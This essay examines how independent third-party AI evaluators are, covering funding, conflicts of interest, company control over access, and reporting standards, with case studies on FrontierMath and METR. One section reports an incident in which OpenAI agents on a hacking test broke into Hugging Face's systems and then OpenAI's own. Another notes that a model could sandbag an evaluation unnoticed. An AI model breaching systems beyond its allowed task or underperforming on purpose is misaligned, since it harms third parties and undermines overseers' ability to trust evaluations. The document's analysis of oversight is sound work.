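Governments can provide a lot of money and have no model to sell. Brundage and colleagues put AISI's funding at £66 million a year and noted that its American counterpart, then called CAISI, had substantially fewer resources. But governments want their countries' AI companies to do well, and a new minister may have little interest in a predecessor's institute. Public funding is most helpful when the law protects the evaluator's budget and right to publish, because a minister who wanted to punish the evaluator would then have to do so publicly.

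A levy spreads the cost across the industry. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a top company would pay $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

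This is the closest proposal to the central pool in Gujarat, and it would do much to stop any one company from shopping for a friendly evaluator. Its weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A plant in the reformed group had to accept the auditor it was given, while a developer that disliked an assessor could leave the fund or contribute less. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Developers would then have a say in who counts as qualified, and they might all prefer undemanding assessors. A compulsory levy, with a regulator setting the qualifications, would be better. The fund would also need something like backchecks, since an assessor with guaranteed work could become lazy instead of biased if no one repeated its tests.

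Insurers have a direct interest in accuracy. If they underestimate a risk, they pay more claims, and if they overestimate it, they lose customers to cheaper rivals. There is a precedent in Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association was the start of TÜV, the group of inspection organizations that now tests cars and medical devices. But Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be global and affect many systems at once, which makes them much harder to insure than boilers. An insurer also has little reason to care about a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, or about harm for which no court would hold its client liable. Insurers would therefore be better suited to fund tests of ordinary failures, such as faulty code or leaked data, than tests of extreme risks.

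Business customers could also pay the evaluator, as investors paid one of the rating agencies that Strobl and Xia studied. These customers want to know whether a product works and have no reason to flatter its maker. But anyone can read a published report, so each customer would prefer that another one paid for it. If the evaluator solves this by selling its reports privately, the public learns nothing from them.

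Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they call for progress toward one by the end of 2026, before the current arrangements become entrenched. Their view that insurers are natural customers for audits deserves some caution, because the paper's many authors include two people from the AI Underwriting Company and staff from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that any change would affect.

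### METR and AVERI

METR does not charge developers, and its funding shows that philanthropy can support at least one evaluator on a substantial scale. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million in 2024 for a collaboration between METR and the research organization RAND, including roughly $17 million for METR. METR's *Updates* lists an August 2026 announcement that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. A small part of METR's income also comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

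Developers do give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could hurt METR by withdrawing them, much as a client can hurt an auditor by taking its business elsewhere. Nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides some access, so free tokens for that purpose are hard to object to, but free tokens for other research are more like a donation. METR could publish the value of the tokens at list prices, so that readers can better judge how much it depends on them, or it could use some of its new money to pay for them.

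METR's rules on donations have become stricter. *FYI*, a METR fundraising post apparently from 2025, said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now bans gifts from lab employees and donations made at their direction. Someone who has left a developer but kept their shares could have much the same financial interest, so a complete rule would also have to cover former employees.

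AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, chose differently and accepted gifts from AI company employees as part of its start-up money. A decent argument for taking them is that employees who pay for outside scrutiny of their own industry may be acting on what they have seen inside it, and a gift from an individual does not give the employer a say in AVERI's decisions. But much of an employee's wealth may be in company shares, and outsiders cannot tell a worried insider from one who hopes for gentle treatment. AVERI probably loses some credibility whatever the donors intended, since Kesselheim's physicians marked down even rigorous trials when industry had paid for them.

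### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In November 2024, it announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that it kept unpublished so that companies could not train their models on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than earlier models. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support. Until then, Epoch AI had not told the public that OpenAI was involved.

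In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict security instructions, including not discussing the problems by email, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch AI co-founder, apologized in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics wanted that in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test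 without training on it, by running the test on many small experimental models and keeping the design choices that raise the score.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It was also finalizing a held-out set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI's account differed slightly from Besiroglu's in saying that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu had also described the held-out set as though it already existed, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician said Epoch AI was still developing it and could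 not yet vouch for OpenAI's score.

Epoch AI later ran its own test of the public version of o3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, the model came third, behind one that scored between 15% and 19%, so it fell well short of the original claim. OpenAI had used a prerelease version in December, and the problem set had changed since then, so the gap does not show that the company cheated. But readers should be able to interpret a discrepancy like this without wondering about a secret contract.

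The harm was to the benchmark's credibility. There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch AI adjusted a score to please it. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. He committed Epoch AI to keeping ownership of the benchmarks it develops in future and giving AI companies equal access to them. He also said it planned to tell all contributors who was paying and would not release a benchmark without disclosing its funders.

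These changes address the right problem. OpenAI's funding gave it ownership of the test and control over when the public learned of the deal, which are more useful to a developer than a favorable comment in a report. However, Epoch AI could not undo the original contract. In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still noted next to the scores that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

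The episode also shows why evaluators take developers' money. Epoch AI said it had approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is a lot for a small nonprofit but almost nothing for OpenAI. A philanthropist could have funded FrontierMath at fairly low cost and kept it independent.

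Epoch AI still works for developers and now lists the jobs publicly. Its *Funders* includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and, for OpenAI, a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. It gives no prices for this work, so readers cannot tell how much income Epoch AI would lose if one of these clients left.

### Shares, jobs and revenue caps

An evaluation organization can be free of financial conflicts and still employ people with a stake in the result. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, often because they used to work there. They may not be able to sell quickly, because several of these companies have been privately held. Brundage and colleagues worry that banning all of these experts would leave too few auditors. They recommend that the lead auditor own no direct shares in the company under review and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.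 Apollo Research goes further and bars anyone with a financial interest in an organization from helping to evaluate it. Apollo's rule seems better for a small team, where a junior member may run the decisive test.

Evaluation organizations can hold shares too. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that they will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a clever hedge, but it means that Epoch AI, which tells the public how fast AI is improving, gains financially when investors become more optimistic about AI. The effect on any single report is probably tiny. Even so, the investments give an argument to skeptics who think evaluators hype AI, and Epoch AI could avoid this by investing in something else.

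The prospect of a future job is harder to regulate than share ownership. Developers pay very well and hire from the same small pool of people as evaluators, so a researcher may be testing a possible future employer. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. They also suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, because research on financial audits has found that this improves the results.

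Epoch AI reported that its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to create Apollo Research, while Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work with AI. Neither move shows that anyone's earlier research was biased. But a person who hopes to sell to developers later has a reason to stay on good terms with them now, and a list of donors won't reveal that reason.

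Revenue caps limit an evaluator's dependence on a single client. In other fields, a common benchmark is that a client threatens an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients to keep each within 15%, and at least ten to keep each within 10%. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher in AI. Alternatively, evaluators could find other customers, such as companies that make less advanced AI. That would make them less dependent on any one developer, provided the other work was testing and not consulting. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, was also earning millions in consulting fees from it.

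### Is philanthropy too concentrated?

These caps usually don't cover donors, though a donor can also become indispensable. According to Epoch AI's list, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts, or roughly 96%. A single grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. The list leaves out small donations and gives no amounts for paid work, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower, but it would still be far above the share that an accountant would accept from one client.

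The objection is stronger for the field as a whole, because the mapping of 519 evaluations found the same few funders behind many of the evaluators. If most evaluators rely on a handful of grantmakers, they may all avoid the same unwelcome conclusion without anyone asking them to. An evaluator with as many donors as METR is in a better position, but METR's donor list does not show how much each one gives, so one or two could still provide most of the money.

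Relying on a few philanthropic funders is still a smaller problem than relying on fees from a few developers. A grantmaker does not own the model, choose which version the evaluator gets, or make access conditional on reading the report before publication. Its bias is also likely to be toward thinking that AI risk is important, rather than toward one company's product. That bias is less of a problem for a reader comparing two models than for one deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all.

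Evaluators can reduce the problem by seeking money from people who disagree about AI, including some who think the risks are overblown. Donors could help by committing several years of funding in advance, so that they couldn't punish a finding by cutting the next payment. This would also make it harder for them to drop an evaluator that did poor work, so multi-year grants make the most sense when someone other than the donor checks the evaluator's results.

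## Can an evaluator be independent of a company that controls its access?

METR takes no fees from developers, but it cannot test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records unless the company grants access. Such an evaluator can be honest and can publish findings the company dislikes, but it is not fully independent, because the company decides what the evaluator sees and whether to grant access again. That control can affect the findings even if the company never edits the report.

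### How access shapes findings

The easiest part of an evaluation for a company to control is the question evaluators are asked to answer. Suppose a company's managers mishandled an accident involving one of its models. If the company asks outsiders to study how the model behaved, their report may be careful and accurate but not mention the managers.

The length of access also matters. An evaluator with two days will run the obvious tests but not investigate a strange result that needs another week. It may also have to accept the company's explanation of that result because it doesn't have time to check.

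The company can also control which version of the model the evaluator uses and how much of its workings the evaluator sees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR said that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Poor access does not always help the company, since an evaluator who can't see how a model reached an answer may overestimate or underestimate the model, but the company knows more than the evaluator about which mistake is likely.

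A company's review before publication can weaken a report even when the company removes only real secrets. If an evaluator thinks a safeguard is weak because of an entry in an internal log, the company may redact that entry as confidential. The evaluator can then publish the criticism without showing the evidence, which looks careless, or soften it, as many would.

Finally, an evaluator may soften its report to keep its access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Even without a threat, an evaluator can see that the developer doesn't have to offer another contract. It may also sincerely believe that a gentler report serves the public better than a blunt one that ends its access, because without it there may be no outside scrutiny at all. That belief makes the pressure harder to resist than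 a bribe, which an honest evaluator would refuse.

### AEF-1 and the AI Assurance Levels

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms for independent evaluations through AEF-1, a standard produced by the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's launch event had speakers from METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce. The standard's conditions cover access, resources, analytic autonomy (the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and draw its own conclusions) and disclosure.

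An evaluator needs access, resources, autonomy and disclosure, because a company that grants one can cancel its benefit by restricting another. Complete access to a model is little use to an evaluator who has two days and can send only a few requests an hour. Plenty of time and computing power won't help an evaluator who has to run the company's own tests. An evaluator with access, resources and autonomy may still reach a sound conclusion that nobody outside the company ever reads. Disclosing the terms lets readers find out which of these things went wrong.

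A shared standard could also improve evaluators' bargaining position. If only one evaluator insists on better terms, a developer can hire a less demanding competitor. If all the well-known evaluators insist on the same terms, the developer has to accept them or explain why it used someone obscure. This only works if evaluators are willing to turn work down, which is hard for people who believe the work is urgent.

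Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit should give its readers, and they describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | How a particular system behaves, assuming the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
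| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | More about the whole company, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company's evidence is genuine | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

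Suppose a company says that only a small team has used its strongest internal model. Roughly speaking, an AAL-1 auditor would compare this with the documents the company supplied. An AAL-2 auditor would also read non-public access records and interview staff. An AAL-3 auditor would examine the systems that produce those records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had altered the records and that no second copy of the model was running elsewhere, which nobody can do yet.

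The levels are useful because they stop a company from presenting a light check as a deep one. A reader who sees that an audit was AAL-1 knows it would probably not have caught a company that lied. But the company still has to agree to an audit at any level. The paper proposes that auditors be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. That freedom may be harder to obtain than more documents, because the company would be agreeing to questions it hasn't heard yet.

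### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows what a well-regarded evaluator could negotiate with four competing companies at once. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes it as a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report, and METR published a single public one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, which may well be true, though there were few others to compare it with.

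The companies could redact their own non-public information, but their right to withdraw silently partway through was more worrying. Suppose five companies had joined, and one had left after METR found it to be much worse than the rest. The public would have received a report on four companies that looked exactly like the one METR published, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company withdrew.

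The right to leave also gives a company influence if it stays. During every argument about a redaction, METR's staff knew that the company could leave without damaging its reputation. But this right may be the reason that four rivals agreed to an untested exercise in which any of them might have come last. Announcing the participants at the start of the next round would be a reasonable compromise, because companies could still leave but people would notice.

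METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations influenced the exercise, and that it dropped some weakly supported, unflattering claims. An evaluator may cut weak criticism more readily than weak praise, which would tilt its report toward the company even if each cut was defensible. METR could check for this bias by listing the claims it dropped and having someone with no stake in the relationship count how many were flattering and how many were unflattering.

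### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first bad behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then announced that METR would help with a third-party assessment of the models' behavior. On July 28, METR published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might need. Its investigators arrived at OpenAI the following evening.

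*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives more detail about the investigators' terms with OpenAI than most evaluators give about their own. Two of the three investigators were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used free API credits worth about $400,000.

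OpenAI defined the period the investigators could examine as June 26 to July 13, and they had seven specific questions to answer. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to fix the problem. The investigation therefore covered the agents' actions much more fully than the company's, although many readers would have wanted an independent opinion on both.

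The return visits show how much access can change a finding. The investigators told OpenAI in their second report that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI responded with a fuller set of transcripts. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the third and last visit. In one small example, the team had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, referred to a phase of a project, but learned on that visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, three capable and honest people would have published a less accurate account, and readers would have had no way to tell.

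OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. The episode also suggests that it helps to write down what is missing while the company can still supply it. A company that wants to cite an outside investigation has a reason not to let it be published with a long list of gaps.

Six days was still very little time. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. Even if they had received them all on the first morning, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. According to Jackson and Ford, these agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators also couldn't query the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

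OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This is a good way to handle a restriction because readers can see where it applied.

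OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and Wijk and colleagues changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of these changes surely improved the report. But most people remember a report's emphasis and not its footnotes, so this kind of feedback can matter more than a redaction. In a footnote, the team says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The team stands by its substantive conclusions.

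Jackson and Ford complained that the company that built the model chose the investigators and decided what they could see. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, went further and argued that no other industry would call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and decline to invite the team again. The commenter also praised the investigators and wanted them to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American plane crash. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the team more than it first promised.

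The critics are right about the word "independent", but dismissing the report would be a mistake. The team read transcripts that OpenAI could have withheld, and published an account that embarrassed the company. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did during the main week of the attack, but it is not evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own 37-page report appeared on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report. Someone who saw both in the news might assume that METR had vouched for OpenAI's version, but the investigators had neither seen it before publication nor checked its claims.

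### OpenAI dismisses METR's technical contact

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would expand outside evaluators' access. Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident.

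OpenAI said it had concluded after a thorough investigation that the three fired employees violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, but it did not publish the specific violations.

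The former employees give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that she had been given access for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

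In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along. They denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newer models were to monitor. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors could see.

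The reasons for the dismissals remain disputed, and outsiders don't have the evidence to settle them. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can act in good faith and still break a rule. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Under its confidentiality policy, staff are not supposed to comment on developers using non-public information, so METR's silence should not count for or against him.

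Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside investigations worse. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI employees to answer questions and collect data. Employees who don't know which answers could get them fired will say less, and an evaluator will not be able to tell whether their answers are complete. If Korbak broke a clear rule, OpenAI could publish the rule without discussing him. That should be easy, since the three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

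There is some evidence that OpenAI did not cut METR off. On October 22, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing an internal OpenAI system and reported a number of vulnerabilities. The exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, but at least OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing the results. METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and went on to review several of Anthropic's risk reports, so evaluators don't automatically lose access when they find flaws. However, a company that invites people to look for flaws wants them to find some. Finding that the company had broken a public promise would test the relationship more.

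### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A competitor could learn a lot from how a company trains its models. Even samples of a model's raw reasoning might help someone imitate it, which is presumably why OpenAI limited the samples in the Hugging Face report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have far more access, but they accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

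Security is a stronger reason to limit access. Every organization with access to an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from, and a small nonprofit will usually have weaker defenses than a large company. A spy might also apply for a job at the evaluator because the developer's own hiring checks are stricter. An evaluator may use a version of the model without its normal restrictions to test whether it can help with a cyberattack, and anyone who stole that access could use the model in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, therefore wants third-party assessments to be secure as well as rigorous.

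METR has elaborate rules to meet these concerns. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about calendar entries that are visible outside meeting rooms, and about betting in public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, since an outsider could work out by elimination what it does have access to. METR runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

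These precautions have drawbacks. If only a few colleagues can see a model's output, fewer people can catch a mistake in the evaluation. Under the rule on public comments, staff are also asked to avoid sweeping judgments about a developer, although they may discuss specific findings. That is sensible for a body that holds companies' secrets, but it prevents some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely about the companies they know best.

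METR's security has been tested at least twice. In a summary dated August 31, 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. The key had little value, since anyone can pay to use public models. But the incidents confirm that evaluators are targets, and the only assurance that nothing sensitive leaked comes from METR itself. Evaluators who ask developers to accept outside checks should expect developers to ask the same of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, which it did soon after publishing a report on someone else's security failure.

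Security can justify limits on who sees sensitive material, where they see it and what they may take away, but it is a much weaker reason to limit the questions an evaluator asks. Three people with security clearance, working in OpenAI's offices on its computers, could have asked why the company took so long to notice the attack without endangering any secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a tight non-disclosure agreement. A developer that cites security should therefore be able to say what harm a particular restriction prevents.

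### Ways to reduce the dependence

The easiest remedy is a better contract. Before the work begins, the company would agree that the evaluator may publish its conclusions and the terms of the engagement. The company would have a fixed time to correct factual errors and identify specific secrets, but it could not block a conclusion or delay the report indefinitely. OpenAI made a limited commitment of this kind when it promised that the Hugging Face investigators could describe their scope and terms, and most of the criticism of the investigation drew on what they disclosed. But a contract protects only the current report, because the company can honor every clause and still never work with the evaluator again.

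Disclosing redactions makes removing material more embarrassing for a company. If readers learn from a report that the company deleted important evidence about a safeguard, they will become suspicious of the safeguard. The Hugging Face report's opening statement relies on this. The weakness is that METR decides which deletions were important, and METR has said it cares about staying on good terms with companies. An outside reader with the unredacted text could check that judgment. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

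Of these remedies, only a legal right of access directly removes the evaluator's fear of losing the next invitation. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the world shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders or share data voluntarily. With a legal right, an evaluator could return to a company it had criticized, and the company could not quietly withdraw access. But a law can't easily make people helpful. The Hugging Face team benefited from high usage limits, a quick supply of new data and employees who explained what the data meant, while a company forced to cooperate might hand over a million files with no explanation. A government could also use the power to harass a company it disliked, or give it to an incompetent evaluator. These problems are reasons to draft the law carefully, but voluntary access is still not an adequate substitute after a serious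 accident.

Embedded staff would help most with scope. Korbak and colleagues describe Altman's September commitment as ongoing, "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Someone who works in the building for months can notice problems that no one thought to put in a contract, and doesn't have to reconstruct an incident from transcripts afterward. But embedded evaluators may come to see the company as its employees do, because they will eat lunch with the staff whose work they judge and may hope to join them. Evaluators could reduce this risk by rotating people every few months and having someone who has never worked on site review their conclusions. The company could also still revoke an embedded evaluator's access, as OpenAI did when it dismissed Korbak and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

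A sensible arrangement would give evaluators a legal right to investigate serious incidents and would embed their staff at developers for everyday scrutiny. In both cases, evaluators would have the right to publish their findings, and any redactions would be disclosed. Legislation will take time, but developers and evaluators could now announce each engagement when it begins and publish its terms. The public would then at least know to ask why if an evaluator left early or never reported.

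## What should an evaluator publish, and what may it withhold?

Readers can judge how independent an evaluator was if it publishes the terms of its engagement, but to judge the result they also need to know how the evaluator got it. A skeptic would want it to publish at least the following.

| What to publish | What a skeptic can check |
|---|---|
| The question, as the evaluator wrote it before testing | Whether the question changed to suit the answer |
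| The tasks, or a description with samples | Whether the tasks bear on the question |
| The exact model version and its safeguards | Whether the public is using the same model |
| Elicitation: tools, prompts, token and time limits | Whether a low score means a weak model or a weak effort |
| Scoring rules, including how cheating counts | Whether a correct answer could fail, or a wrong one pass |
| Number of runs and the uncertainty | Whether a difference could be luck |
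| Exclusions, with reasons | Whether the result depends on what the evaluator threw out |
| Access terms | What the evaluator could not see |
| Everyone who could edit or block the report | Whose approval the wording needed |
| Findings that went against the evaluator's expectations | Whether the evaluator reports results it didn't want |

Exclusions are easy to overlook. METR's ratings of task difficulty, for example, leave out people who didn't finish. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, points out that the human testers could drop a task that was going badly and mostly had to stop after eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in five and seven hours, and a third would have needed twelve. METR would rate the task at about six hours, but including the third person would raise this to seven and a half. Leaving such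 people out therefore tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are, and models look weaker. The contributor could make this point because METR had published its method. After METR's researchers replied, the contributor revised the post.

Publishing unwelcome findings is useful evidence of an evaluator's honesty. METR worries about rapid progress in AI, but it published a 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2025) wrote that it had tried to head off predictable misreadings "without distorting results to fit our own particular worldview". Evaluators could provide such evidence routinely by writing down what they expect before each test and reporting how often they were wrong.

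A report should also list the kinds of material a developer removed. Sato, a METR employee, listed the kinds removed from a report OpenAI had reviewed, which included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. But he did so in a comment on LessWrong, where few readers of the report would look.

### What reports leave out

*Audit Cards* scored evaluation reports on six kinds of information: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (such as how the evaluators were chosen and paid), and who reviewed the work. Each kind was worth up to two points. The paper's first version covered 20 reports on frontier systems, from developers and outsiders, and a revised version covers 24.

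In the first version, reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They scored worst on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15), the subjects skeptics ask about most. Only three of the 20 gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison. No report included an expiry condition for its findings, such as further training of the model. Evaluators were rarely breaking a rule, since only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study called for reporting on access and resources.

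The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report would get full marks for review if it disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The averages are also out of date for the best evaluators, because METR's 2026 reports contain much more about its access and terms.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that most published scores lack even basic technical details. The paper covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on output length was missing from about 96%, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, was missing from 94%. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of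 the basic settings and the outsiders' contained about 17%.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric. Some of those differences probably come from chance or different setups, but readers can't tell which when the setups aren't reported.

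These figures may overstate the problem, because Reuel and colleagues drew on databases and leaderboards, and a developer could have published a setting elsewhere. The project's live site, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covers more results and reports that 78% of them have something missing. However, a smaller study found a similar problem. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and judged that readers could directly verify only 21% of the claims from what the developers had released.

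### Open tests leak

An evaluator loses little by publishing the settings, but publishing the tasks can ruin the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of any public test. A model that has seen them will probably do better on the test than on similar problems it hasn't seen.

SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of AI programming, had this problem. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asked models to fix the bugs. A fix passed if it satisfied automatic checks that the model could not see. Some of the checks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

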